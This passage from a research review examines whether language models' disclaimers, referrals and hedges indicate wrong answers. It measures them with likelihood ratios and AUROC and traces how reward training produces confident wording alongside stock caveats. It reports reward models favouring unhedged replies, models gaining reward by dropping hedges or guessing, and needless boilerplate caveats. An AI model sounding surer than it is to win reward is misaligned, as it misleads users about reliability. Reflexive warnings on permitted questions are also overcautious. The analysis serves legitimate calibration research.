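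Pooling the two models makes disclaimers look like a weak warning sign. Of the 40 answers with a disclaimer, 23 are right (58%), compared with 107 of the 160 without one (67%). This gap appears only because most of the disclaimers come from the less accurate model, so it doesn't help someone who uses only one of the models.

The correlation may simply reflect the models' age. Newer models tended to read images better, and they came out when disclaimers were becoming less common. To find out whether a disclaimer marks a doubtful answer, researchers would need to compare answers from the same model, as Sharma and colleagues suggest for future research.

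### Law and finance

Legal answers include a referral about as often as medical ones. Escher and colleagues turned 65 court cases about people who gave legal help without a licence into conversations with three requests each, on matters such as immigration and foreclosure. They tested 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 on these conversations. Of 26,910 answers, 81.0% referred the user to a lawyer or a legal aid organisation. The figure fell to 61.5% when weak suggestions, such as considering having a lawyer look over the documents, were excluded.

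The referral rate ranged from 96.0% for Google's small Gemma 2 2B to 38.8% for the newest model in the test, an OpenAI model from October 2026. Escher and colleagues conclude that newer models refer people less often, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). There was stronger evidence that models refer people less as a conversation continues, since the rate fell from the first request to the second in 22 of the 23 models, typically by about 13 percentage points.

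The models often gave legal advice and a referral in the same answer. By the courts' standards, 58.4% of the answers contained legal advice that only lawyers may give. Since 81.0% contained a referral, at least 39% contained both.

Escher and colleagues did not count statements such as "I'm not a lawyer", and there seems to be no recent count of them elsewhere. For finance, there seems to be no count at all of how often answers carry a disclaimer or a referral. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 American adults write requests for help with spending and investing, and studied what GPT-5.2 recommended. They used a second model to turn each reply into figures for saving and investment, which kept the recommendation but not the wording around it.

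### What users actually see

All the large counts come from test questions that researchers put to the models outside the companies' own apps, not from logs of people's conversations. The patients' questions in Reis's study were originally written to doctors. The models received no system prompt in *Curbside Chatbots*, and only "You are a helpful assistant" in Reis's study. A company's own app may behave differently. In the system prompt for its Claude app, Anthropic asks Claude to note that it isn't a lawyer or financial advisor, which would make disclaimers more common there than in an API test. Long conversations could have the opposite effect if referrals become rarer after the first reply, as they did in the legal test.

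The choice of test questions can also change the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a capacity disclaimer to 80.7% of its mental health answers in the test by Sharma and colleagues, but to 13% in *Curbside Chatbots*. One test used short questions like those people type into a search engine, while the other described a case and asked what the model would recommend. The tests also differed in when they were run and how they detected disclaimers, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often GPT-3.5's users saw them.

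## Does a caveat tell the reader whether the answer is right?

A caveat that appears on every answer can't help a reader pick out the wrong ones. Hedges on specific claims are slightly more useful. When models hedge without being asked, the hedged answers are wrong more often than the others, but most wrong answers carry no hedge. Nearly all the direct evidence is about hedges like these. Research on stock disclaimers such as "I'm not a doctor" has mostly measured how often they appear, not whether the answers that carry them are less reliable.

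### Measuring what a caveat adds

Suppose a model puts a caveat on 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The caveat's *likelihood ratio* is 30% divided by 10%, or 3. A reader who sees the caveat should multiply the odds that the answer is wrong by 3. If one answer in five is wrong, the odds of an error are 1 to 4 before the reader sees the caveat and 3 to 4 afterwards, so the chance of an error rises from 20% to 43%. A caveat that is equally common on right and wrong answers has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

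*Mutual information* is the average amount by which a signal reduces the reader's uncertainty, counting the answers without a caveat as well as those with one. Its unit is the bit. A reader who thinks an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong needs one bit to settle the matter. If the chance of an error is p, the reader needs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 0.72 for an error rate of 20%. The mutual information is this amount minus the average amount the reader still needs after checking for a caveat.

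The third measure, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that the signal ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. For a caveat that is either present or absent, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates, so the caveat in the example scores 0.6. All three measure discrimination, not calibration.

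If a model adds a caveat to every answer, the caveat gives the reader no information about whether a particular answer is right. Its likelihood ratio is 1 and its AUROC is 0.5, because it appears on all the right answers and all the wrong ones. The same is true of a caveat added to 30% of answers at random. A warning on every answer can teach a new user that chatbots make mistakes, but only the first time they read it.

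A caveat triggered by a topic can look informative when it isn't. Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical questions, 200 of them wrongly, and 1,000 general questions, 50 of them wrongly. It puts "I'm not a doctor" on every medical answer and on nothing else. Overall, the disclaimer appears on 80% of the wrong answers and 46% of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.75. But someone who asks about ibuprofen already knows the question is medical, and among medical answers the ratio is 1. A fair test must therefore compare answers to the same kind of question.

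A caveat that almost never appears can also convey only a little information per answer, because a signal that rarely varies carries little information. In *Curbside Chatbots*, the audit of mental health answers, Claude Fable 5 added a capacity disclaimer to 1.2% of its answers. At that rate, the disclaimer could convey at most 0.09 bits per answer, even if the model placed it perfectly.

### Hedges that nobody asked for

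In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' unprompted hedges distinguish wrong answers from right ones. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight (downloadable) models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Each question had a complete version and a version without the detail that identified its subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

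Two raters judged whether each reply was right, wrong or not an answer, and sorted its wording into three levels. Phrases such as "I think" and "might" counted as hedged, and words such as "definitely" as assertive. Plain statements and milder qualifiers such as "likely" fell in between.

The models answered nearly all of the complete questions and got 39.1% of those answers wrong. When the key detail was missing, they asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and got 52.0% of those answers wrong. Over both versions, hedges appeared on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The published rates imply these counts:

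| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |
| All answers | 518 | 651 | 44.3% |

The hedge's likelihood ratio is 24.7 divided by 11.1, or about 2.2. Before a reader looks at the wording, the odds of an error are 518 to 651, or about 0.8 to 1. A hedge raises them to about 1.8 to 1, which corresponds to the 64.0% error rate in the table.

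Only 17% of the answers had a hedge. With an error rate of 44.3%, a reader needs 0.991 bits of information to know whether an answer is right. The reader still needs 0.943 bits after seeing a hedge and 0.972 after seeing none, which average 0.967 when weighted by how often each occurs. Checking for a hedge therefore supplies about 0.023 bits, or 2.4% of what the reader needs. Sadi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.56 for their three levels of wording.

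The practical benefit is just as small. A reader who discarded every hedged answer would reduce the error rate from 44.3% to 40.2% but lose 11% of the right answers.

Hedges were less useful when the question was incomplete, even though readers needed them more. The models hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions and 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of right answers they hedged doubled, from 8.2% to 16.4%, so the likelihood ratio fell from about 2.7 to 1.7. By these figures, an answer without a hedge was wrong about 35% of the time if the question was complete and 49% if it was incomplete. The models stated what they had assumed or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions.

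These numbers depend on some debatable choices. The raters at first agreed only moderately about the wording. After they reread the definitions and scored it again, they agreed perfectly on the answers both had rated. They had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers later reclassified 247 replies. "Likely" did not count as a hedge, so some "unhedged" answers contained a mild one.

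The setup may also have discouraged hedging. The system prompt asked for concise answers, and the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The test included no proprietary model, so 0.56 is not an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude. Even among the five models tested, the share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

Models may do better when a question has an obvious fault. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) measured how often models mentioned the underlying problem when they gave wrong answers to unanswerable questions. The rate was 69.7% for Claude, 60.4% for GPT and 42.2% for Phi, a family of small Microsoft models. These rates are much higher than the hedging rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, but a likelihood ratio also requires the rate at which the same models raise a problem when their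 answer is right.

### Hedges on request

Hedges are more informative when someone asks the model for them. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, instructed 80 models to answer difficult multiple-choice questions and express their uncertainty, then used another model to rate how doubtful the wording sounded. These ratings generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than either the models' own numerical confidence scores or the probabilities the models assigned to the words they wrote.

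For small models, this success is partly misleading. They often ignored the instructions or expressed no uncertainty, and the judge tended to rate such replies as very uncertain. Many of these replies were also wrong, so part of the link between the ratings and errors came from failures to follow instructions rather than from hedging.

Even an informative hedge can mislead a reader who takes it at face value. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used surveys of people to assign a probability to each of 115 phrases. They then asked models to use such phrases and checked whether those probabilities predicted which answers were right. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics, AUROC was 0.41, so the model's more confident wording tended to accompany its wrong answers.

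The researchers then used each model's record of right and wrong answers to work out what probability each of its phrases should stand for. In six tests with these corrected values, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.72. On one set of science questions, the corrected value for GPT-4o's "very likely" was about 36%, while people take the phrase to mean about 85%. Someone reading a single reply can't make this correction, though a developer with hundreds of marked answers can.

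Another weakness is that many answers contain no words that indicate a level of confidence. In the system tested in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), each answer includes a claim from the model's own knowledge, worded as "as far as I know". When a Qwen model wrote the answers, accuracy fell as the wording of these claims became less confident. Claims worded as confident were right 79.9% of the time, those with "I believe" or "likely" 41.7%, and those with "not sure" or "possibly" 28.3%. But 67% of the answers contained none of these words, and those were right 58.7% of the time. By the calculation used above, the wording supplied about 0.047 of the 0.96 bits needed, or 5%, which is twice the figure for unprompted hedges.

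Confidence scores extracted from a model, for example by comparing its repeated answers, are a better signal than caveats of whether an answer is right. In the research that Yona and colleagues reviewed in 2026, such scores typically reach an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. Ordinary readers see the caveat but not the score, so they miss much of the available information.

These scores also have limits. At an AUROC of 0.85, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% would also remove about 28% of the correct ones. Yona and colleagues calculate that this loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95, which no method they found had reached on questions that depend on knowledge.

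### Do hedges track the model's own uncertainty?

Hedges might match the model's intrinsic confidence even if they reveal little about whether an answer is right. A reader could then at least infer from a hedge that the model might answer differently if asked again.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised the most widely used measure. They estimate intrinsic confidence as the share of 20 repeated answers that don't contradict the first one. To estimate decisiveness, they have a second model judge, from the first answer's wording alone, how likely a reader would think it is to be true. For an answer with one claim,

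faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|.

If 12 of the 20 repeated answers agree with "The adult dose is 400 mg", intrinsic confidence is 0.6. The flat wording has a decisiveness of about 1, so faithfulness is 0.6. If the model had written "It's probably 400 mg" and the judge had scored the decisiveness of that wording at 0.7, faithfulness would be 0.9. Faithfulness falls when an answer hedges too much as well as when it hedges too little.

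If these scores were simply averaged, a model with high intrinsic confidence in most of its answers could score well by never hedging. The researchers therefore sort answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence and give each band equal weight in a score called conditional mean faithful generation, or *cMFG*. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because its faithfulness rises evenly from 0 in the lowest band to 1 in the highest.

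In the 2024 tests of GPT and Gemini models, the models didn't hedge when given ordinary prompts, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the models were prompted to hedge, the best score rose to 0.70, but decisiveness still correlated only weakly with intrinsic confidence. Yona and colleagues report that by 2026 leading models typically scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

Scores in that range are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. Although 0.5 is the usual baseline for wording unrelated to confidence, the formula gives a higher score to a model that uses the same moderate hedge every time. A model that always sounds 80% sure scores 0.66, and one that always sounds 50% sure scores 0.75. Neither model's wording gives the reader any information about a particular answer. A model could therefore go from 0.5 to 0.7 just by adding "probably" to every answer, so the weak correlation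 is more informative than the score.

Both cMFG and the human-based values for phrases are based on the assumption that a model's words mean what people would take them to mean. But a model might use hedges consistently in its own way, such as always using "perhaps" with answers it would repeat 90% of the time. Liu and Cohan, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use a hedge when uncertain. To find what each phrase meant by the model's own standard, they calculated the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences containing it.

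Within one set of questions, these meanings were fairly stable. The average gap between a phrase's estimated meaning and the model's confidence in new sentences that used it was between 0.08 and 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers applied the same meanings to a different set of questions, the gap grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. "I think" might therefore accompany fairly high confidence on an easy topic and low confidence on a hard one.

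The different phrases also meant nearly the same thing. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical spread between their values was 8% of the average value, and no model's spread exceeded 29%. The models' intrinsic confidence usually ranged from 0 to 1, so there was plenty of uncertainty to express. Larger models used phrases more consistently but distinguished less between them.

A reader can learn something from whether Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged, but little from which hedge it used. Most models seemed to keep their phrases in roughly the same order from one set of questions to another, but much of that consistency came from Liu and Cohan's decision to count the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they removed it, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

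This happens even though models seem to rank probability words much as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found this similarity, but also found that models assign the words poorly calibrated values. A model that ranks "probable" above "possible" may still choose the wrong one for its own answer.

Asking for a number instead of a word doesn't solve the problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, they compared this rating with the probability the model gave to the option it chose. The average correlation across individual answers was 0.135, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

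The researchers call stated confidence a "lossy channel". If a model rates nearly everything 8, 9 or 10, many different internal states produce the same rating, and the reader can't tell them apart. Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt also raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its connection to their internal probabilities. A likely explanation, from Wang and Zhang's *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), is that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge.

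Part of the problem is that models can be poor at translating numbers into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions from another system, so the models didn't have to judge their own knowledge. They only had to choose descriptions from fixed lists, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain" for the chance of the event, and from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain" for the firmness of the prediction. The models usually made the same choice when given the same input again, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the numbers, especially for firmness. Supplying the relevant statistics directly didn't fix this. The subject of the prediction, such as cancer or restaurants, could also change the results.

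### What about stock disclaimers?

All of this concerns hedges, which refer to a claim. A model might hedge the ibuprofen dose because it gives different answers when asked repeatedly. "I'm not a doctor" is true of the model whether or not its answers agree, so there is less reason to expect that caveat to vary with the model's uncertainty.

The evidence on stock cautions is indirect. Sharma and colleagues found a correlation across models, and Reis found a link between referrals and urgency. Neither finding shows whether an answer with a stock caution is more likely to be wrong than the same model's other answers.

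Sadi and colleagues also ran a small test of safety caveats, which warn about a danger, unlike hedges and capacity disclaimers. They asked the five models 50 harmless questions with a safety aspect, such as why people should never mix bleach and ammonia. They asked each question once on its own and three times with an opening that identified the user.

| Who seemed to be asking | Answers with a safety caveat |
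|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 90.8% |
| A patient "just prescribed this" | 99.2% |
| A physician | 94.4% |
| A pharmacology researcher | 89.6% |

The raters recorded only whether a caveat was present, not whether the answer was right, so the test gives no likelihood ratio for errors. It does show that an opening with no bearing on the facts can change how often caveats appear. For example, bleach and ammonia react the same way whoever asks about them. Claiming expertise, though, did not make caveats significantly rarer.

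To test this directly, researchers would ask one model many questions on a single topic, all with known answers. Experts would mark the answers with the caveats removed, so that the caveats couldn't influence the marking. The researchers would record capacity disclaimers, referrals and hedges separately, and compare how often each appeared in right and wrong answers. They would also have to keep the type of request and the apparent user constant, since both affect the number of caveats. To study the answers people actually receive, they would have to run the test in the company's own app, with its system prompt.

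Asking each question repeatedly would add a check on intrinsic confidence. If the model gave the same correct dose every time and still wrote "I'm not a doctor", the disclaimer would count as boilerplate under the first section's test. The researchers could also borrow the paired design of *Wrong with Confidence*, for example by asking for a child's dose of ibuprofen with and without the child's weight. The topic and the danger are the same in both versions, but the question is harder to answer correctly without the weight. A disclaimer that responds to reliability should appear more often in that version.

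The test would have to be large if disclaimers are rare. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers are wrong, and disclaimers are twice as common on wrong answers as on right ones. If the model adds disclaimers to 11% of its answers, researchers would need to grade about 800 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 1.2%, researchers would need nearly 9,000. For models that almost never add disclaimers, the result would hardly matter to readers.

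### Caveats as a sign of what is at stake

Defenders of stock caveats can reply that correctness is the wrong test. People should check an answer more carefully when a mistake would be costly, even if a mistake is no more likely. If p is the chance of an error, L the harm it would cause and c the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

Suppose an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong and takes five minutes to check. Checking is probably too much trouble for a quiz question, but well worth it for a dose of medicine. A caveat that draws attention to the harm an error would cause can improve the reader's decision about whether to check, without indicating how likely the answer is to be wrong.

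This reply is sound, but a caveat signals high stakes only if it appears more often when the stakes are high and gives readers information they don't already have.

The safety caveats in *Wrong with Confidence* offer limited support. In all five models, they were most common after the opening about a new prescription. But the same opening also preceded questions about ladders and grease fires, and Sadi and colleagues decline to treat the result as an effect of being a patient. Caveats were also common without any opening, appearing in 90.8% of answers, so seeing one would multiply the odds that the user had just received a prescription by only 1.09. Urgent referrals are more informative, because they mostly appear in answers about urgent symptoms.

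The usual wording is also poorly suited to warning people about harm. "I'm not a doctor" describes the speaker, and "I may be wrong" refers to the chance of error. Neither mentions the harm an error could do. Someone asking about a medicine generally knows that medicines can be dangerous, but may not know that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people who take blood thinners. A warning about that would tell them what could go wrong and whether it applies to them, even if the model were certain of the dose.

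## How does training produce the caveat and the confidence together?

The same training can teach a model to add warnings and to sound certain, because it rewards the two habits for different reasons. Safety guidance favours warnings on certain topics, while raters tend to prefer answers without hedges. Neither reward depends much on whether the answer is likely to be right, so a guess can score well if it sounds confident and includes a stock warning. Experiments support parts of this account, mainly the preference for confident wording, but the rest is inference because developers do not publish their full reward schemes.

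### How a topic acquires a warning

In May 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI intended researchers and data labellers to follow the document when creating data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training. OpenAI had based parts of the text on instructions already used for that purpose, and was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly.

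Guidance like this can reach a model through example answers. A writer might answer the ibuprofen question well and, following the guidance, end with "Talk to a pharmacist". Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write similar replies. The writer knows that the question is about medicine, but not whether the model has learned the right dose, so such examples can teach the model to add referrals to medical answers but not to add them when it is unsure.

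Yona and colleagues describe the same difficulty with hedges. Training examples are fixed, but the right amount of doubt depends on what the model knows at that point in its training. If the answer in an example is "I don't know" and the model could have answered the question, the model learns to express doubt it doesn't have. It may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. Adding a disclaimer to every medical answer is a cruder version of this shortcut.

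Rater instructions can have a similar effect. If they call for a referral on medical questions, a rater can quickly see whether an answer contains one. Checking a dose takes longer and may require expertise, so the scores may reflect the presence of a referral more reliably than the accuracy of the dose. No developer seems to have published data showing this.

Developers also have models grade responses against a written list of criteria. "Recommends a professional where appropriate" is easier to grade than "sounds no surer than it should", because the second requires information about how sure the model was. OpenAI tests how well its models follow the Spec, and reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole Spec, so they don't show how well the models follow the parts about caveats. Testing a model doesn't change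 it, but OpenAI says it can both "train toward" the Spec and "evaluate against" it.

### What the developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec has had separate rules for risky topics and for uncertainty. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules of the February 2025 version with their levels of authority. "Provide information without giving regulated advice" was a developer-level rule, which a company building a product on the model could change but a user could not. "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, the weakest level, which the context of a conversation could override without an explicit instruction.

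OpenAI's rule on regulated advice covered legal, medical and financial matters. OpenAI wanted the model to give people information, be clear about its limitations, suggest a professional when suitable, and keep any disclaimer concise. The topic triggers this rule, so a model could follow it fully without checking whether its answer was right.

The guideline on uncertainty did depend on the answer. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Training a model on that ranking would encourage it to hedge when unsure. But the ranking doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, so it doesn't determine how unsure the model should be before it hedges.

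In the April 2025 version, OpenAI listed expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors. In the October 2025 version, it included protecting itself "from legal and reputational harm" among its general goals, which may partly explain the warnings on regulated topics.

OpenAI revised the Spec twice in the second half of 2026. In August it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (*Model Release Notes*). In October it reorganised the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*) and dropped most of its detailed instructions on style. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new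 version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic relies less on rules in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. It lists needless caveats there as a sign of excessive caution. It also asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to express neither more nor less confidence in its beliefs than it has. If training fully achieved this, Claude's hedges would reflect its actual uncertainty and boilerplate would be rare. But Anthropic's system prompt for the Claude app still has Claude add a disclaimer on legal and financial topics.

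Both companies have asked for fewer or shorter warnings as well as for honest doubt. A developer can remove needless disclaimers by penalising them, which may be one reason they have become rarer, without necessarily making the remaining answers more candid about doubt. The published texts also describe goals rather than results. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

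### Why plain statements score well

The most direct evidence on confident wording comes from 2023 models. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident openings 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. The openings didn't name a capital, so the accuracy of the answers can't explain the difference.

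These scores fit the behaviour of models after preference training. A plain statement scores highest when nobody asks the model how sure it is, but when the prompt calls for some expression of confidence, a booster scores higher than a hedge. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models, mostly using prompts of the second kind. The base model and the fine-tuned model used more hedges than boosters, while the model that also went through RLHF did the reverse. The Llama 2 models showed the same reversal, but their chat versions had both fine-tuning and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

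The preference data behind the reward model shows the same pattern, but more weakly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the raters seem to have disliked hedges more than they liked displays of certainty.

That dislike may reflect the accuracy of hedged answers rather than their wording. When Zhou and colleagues had nine models answer multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of those with boosters. If the same pattern held in the preference data, a rater who cared only about accuracy would reject hedged answers more often. The reward model's scores are better evidence of a bias against the wording itself, because the text it scored contained no answers. However, the scores come from a single small model scoring incomplete sentences,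 and a current commercial reward model might behave differently.

Leng and colleagues (2025) later found a similar bias in other reward models, which often favour highly confident replies whether or not they are correct (as reported in Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*). A chat model trained against such a reward model becomes overconfident.

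Model judges can have the same problem as human raters. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* that model judges, including GPT-4o, penalized answers for containing hedges or boosters, and penalized hedges more. If a developer uses such a judge to score training answers, a model can gain reward by deleting "probably" without learning anything new.

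### What training does to the underlying confidence

Post-training, the stages that turn a base model into a chat model, can make a model more confident in its answers as well as firmer in its wording. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, using six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each in a base and a post-trained version. They read each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the four options, then measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

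| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Post-trained, without the chat format | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Post-trained, in the chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Post-training made the models slightly more accurate but much less well calibrated. Formatting the question as a chat made calibration a little worse still, but most of the loss of calibration occurred even without that format. The effect varied widely between models. The calibration gap rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for the larger Llama model and from 6.2 to 42.1 points for the smaller Gemma model.

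Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models rated an answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared to be their own. They showed the models the same answer either as the assistant's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. When the models chose from seven descriptions ranging from "very low" to "very high", their confidence averaged 27 points higher for the answer attributed to the assistant. The difference was under 3 points for the larger Llama model and 46 points for the larger Qwen model.

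These tests measured probabilities and the confidence the models stated when asked, so they don't show how the models would word an ordinary answer. They also treated post-training as a single step, so the rise in confidence could come from fine-tuning, preference training or both.

One proposed mechanism is *preference collapse*, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute to Xiao and colleagues (2025). Training pushes a model towards the answers that raters prefer and away from alternatives that might also be right. Suppose a base model outputs 400 mg six times out of ten and 200 mg the other four. If raters usually prefer 400 mg, the trained model may give that answer nearly every time, even without new evidence about the dose.

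This complicates the idea of faithful uncertainty. After such training, the model's repeated answers would agree, so the flat statement "The adult dose is 400 mg" would match its intrinsic confidence better than before. The wording would be more faithful only because the model had become more confident.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary scoring rewards models for guessing when they are uncertain. Most of the influential benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance q of being right therefore earns q points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever q is above zero, even for the birth year of an obscure painter. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score better only when q was above 50%.

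Their argument starts earlier, in pretraining. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that has hardly seen them can't work them out from other facts. Yona and colleagues cite a related proof by Kalai and Vempala (2024) that a calibrated model must sometimes invent such facts. Scoring models by accuracy then gives developers little reason to train them to hold back when this happens.

The arithmetic is sound, but a benchmark measures a model after training and doesn't reward it. Kalai and colleagues assume that developers choose training methods that improve their benchmark scores, which is likely but hard to verify from outside. The argument applies more directly when developers use right-or-wrong scoring as the reward itself, as they often do for mathematics and code. Yona and colleagues report that models trained to reason at length often invent more facts and decline to answer less often,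 but they also cite findings that reasoning models express their confidence better.

The argument also explains guessing better than it explains confident wording. Accuracy-only scoring gives "1874" and "probably 1874" the same point, so even a slight preference for plain or brief answers can lead a model to drop the "probably". Developers also train for brevity. For example, Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records an October 2026 update to make some of GPT-6's replies in ChatGPT more concise.

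### How the two rewards combine

An invented example shows how these pressures could produce a confident answer with a stock caveat. Suppose a developer scores each answer by adding up a few parts. A decisive answer gets 1.0 and a hedged one 0.7. On a topic the developer has flagged as risky, such as medicine, a caveat adds 0.3 for safety but subtracts 0.1 for helpfulness.

A decisive answer with a caveat then scores 1.2, compared with 1.0 for a decisive answer without one, 0.9 for a hedged answer with a caveat and 0.7 for a hedged answer without one. This combination of decisiveness and a caveat scores highest no matter how likely the answer is to be wrong, because the score doesn't depend on that likelihood.

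Now suppose the developer also penalises errors, by 0.8 if the answer was decisive and 0.2 if it was hedged. If p is the chance of an error, the average score is 1.2 − 0.8p for a decisive answer with a caveat and 0.9 − 0.2p for a hedged one with a caveat. The two are equal when

0.3 = 0.6p,

which gives p = 50%.

| Answer on a flagged topic | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 50% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
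| Decisive, with caveat | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Decisive, no caveat | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Hedged, with caveat | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Hedged, no caveat | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

These scores follow OpenAI's ranking, in which a confident right answer is best and a confident wrong one is worst, but the model still scores higher by stating a dose without a hedge when there is a 40% chance that it is wrong. For hedging to score higher whenever the chance of error is above 20%, the developer would have to raise the difference between the two penalties from 0.6 to 1.5.

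The penalty affects when the model should hedge, but not when it should add a caveat. A caveat adds 0.2 to the score on a flagged topic, however unsure the model is, and subtracts 0.1 on any other topic. A model that maximised this score would add a caveat to every medical answer and to nothing else, so the caveat would be boilerplate by the first section's test.

The penalty also works only if raters notice the errors. If they catch half of them, the expected penalties fall to 0.4p and 0.1p, and the decisive answer scores higher on average at every chance of error below 100%. This could matter most in medicine and law, where untrained raters have trouble spotting errors.

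The developer might later find the caveats tiresome and raise their helpfulness penalty from 0.1 to 0.4. Adding a caveat would then reduce the total reward by 0.1 even on flagged topics, so the model would drop it from every answer. But the model's choice between decisive and hedged wording would not change, and a reader would get the same unhedged answer of 400 mg without the disclaimer.

Real reward schemes are unlikely to be this simple. A reward model usually gives one score to the whole answer, and raters might dislike a confident claim combined with a warning more than either part alone. Of the numbers in the example, the advantage of decisive wording has the best experimental support, because researchers have measured such a bias in open reward models. The bonus for a caveat is an inference from developers' guidance and from the fact that topics and types of request trigger caveats.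 The penalties are the least certain, since outsiders don't know how often developers catch errors or how heavily they penalize them. A developer could test this explanation by training copies of one base model with different bonuses and penalties, then counting the caveats and hedges in right and wrong answers.

### Could something else explain the pattern?

Models may pick up both the caveat and the confidence from learning to predict professional writing, before anyone rates their answers. A medical website, for example, may state a dose without qualification and carry a notice at the bottom that the page is not medical advice. This explanation is consistent with the observation in the first section that base models tend not to express doubt unprompted.

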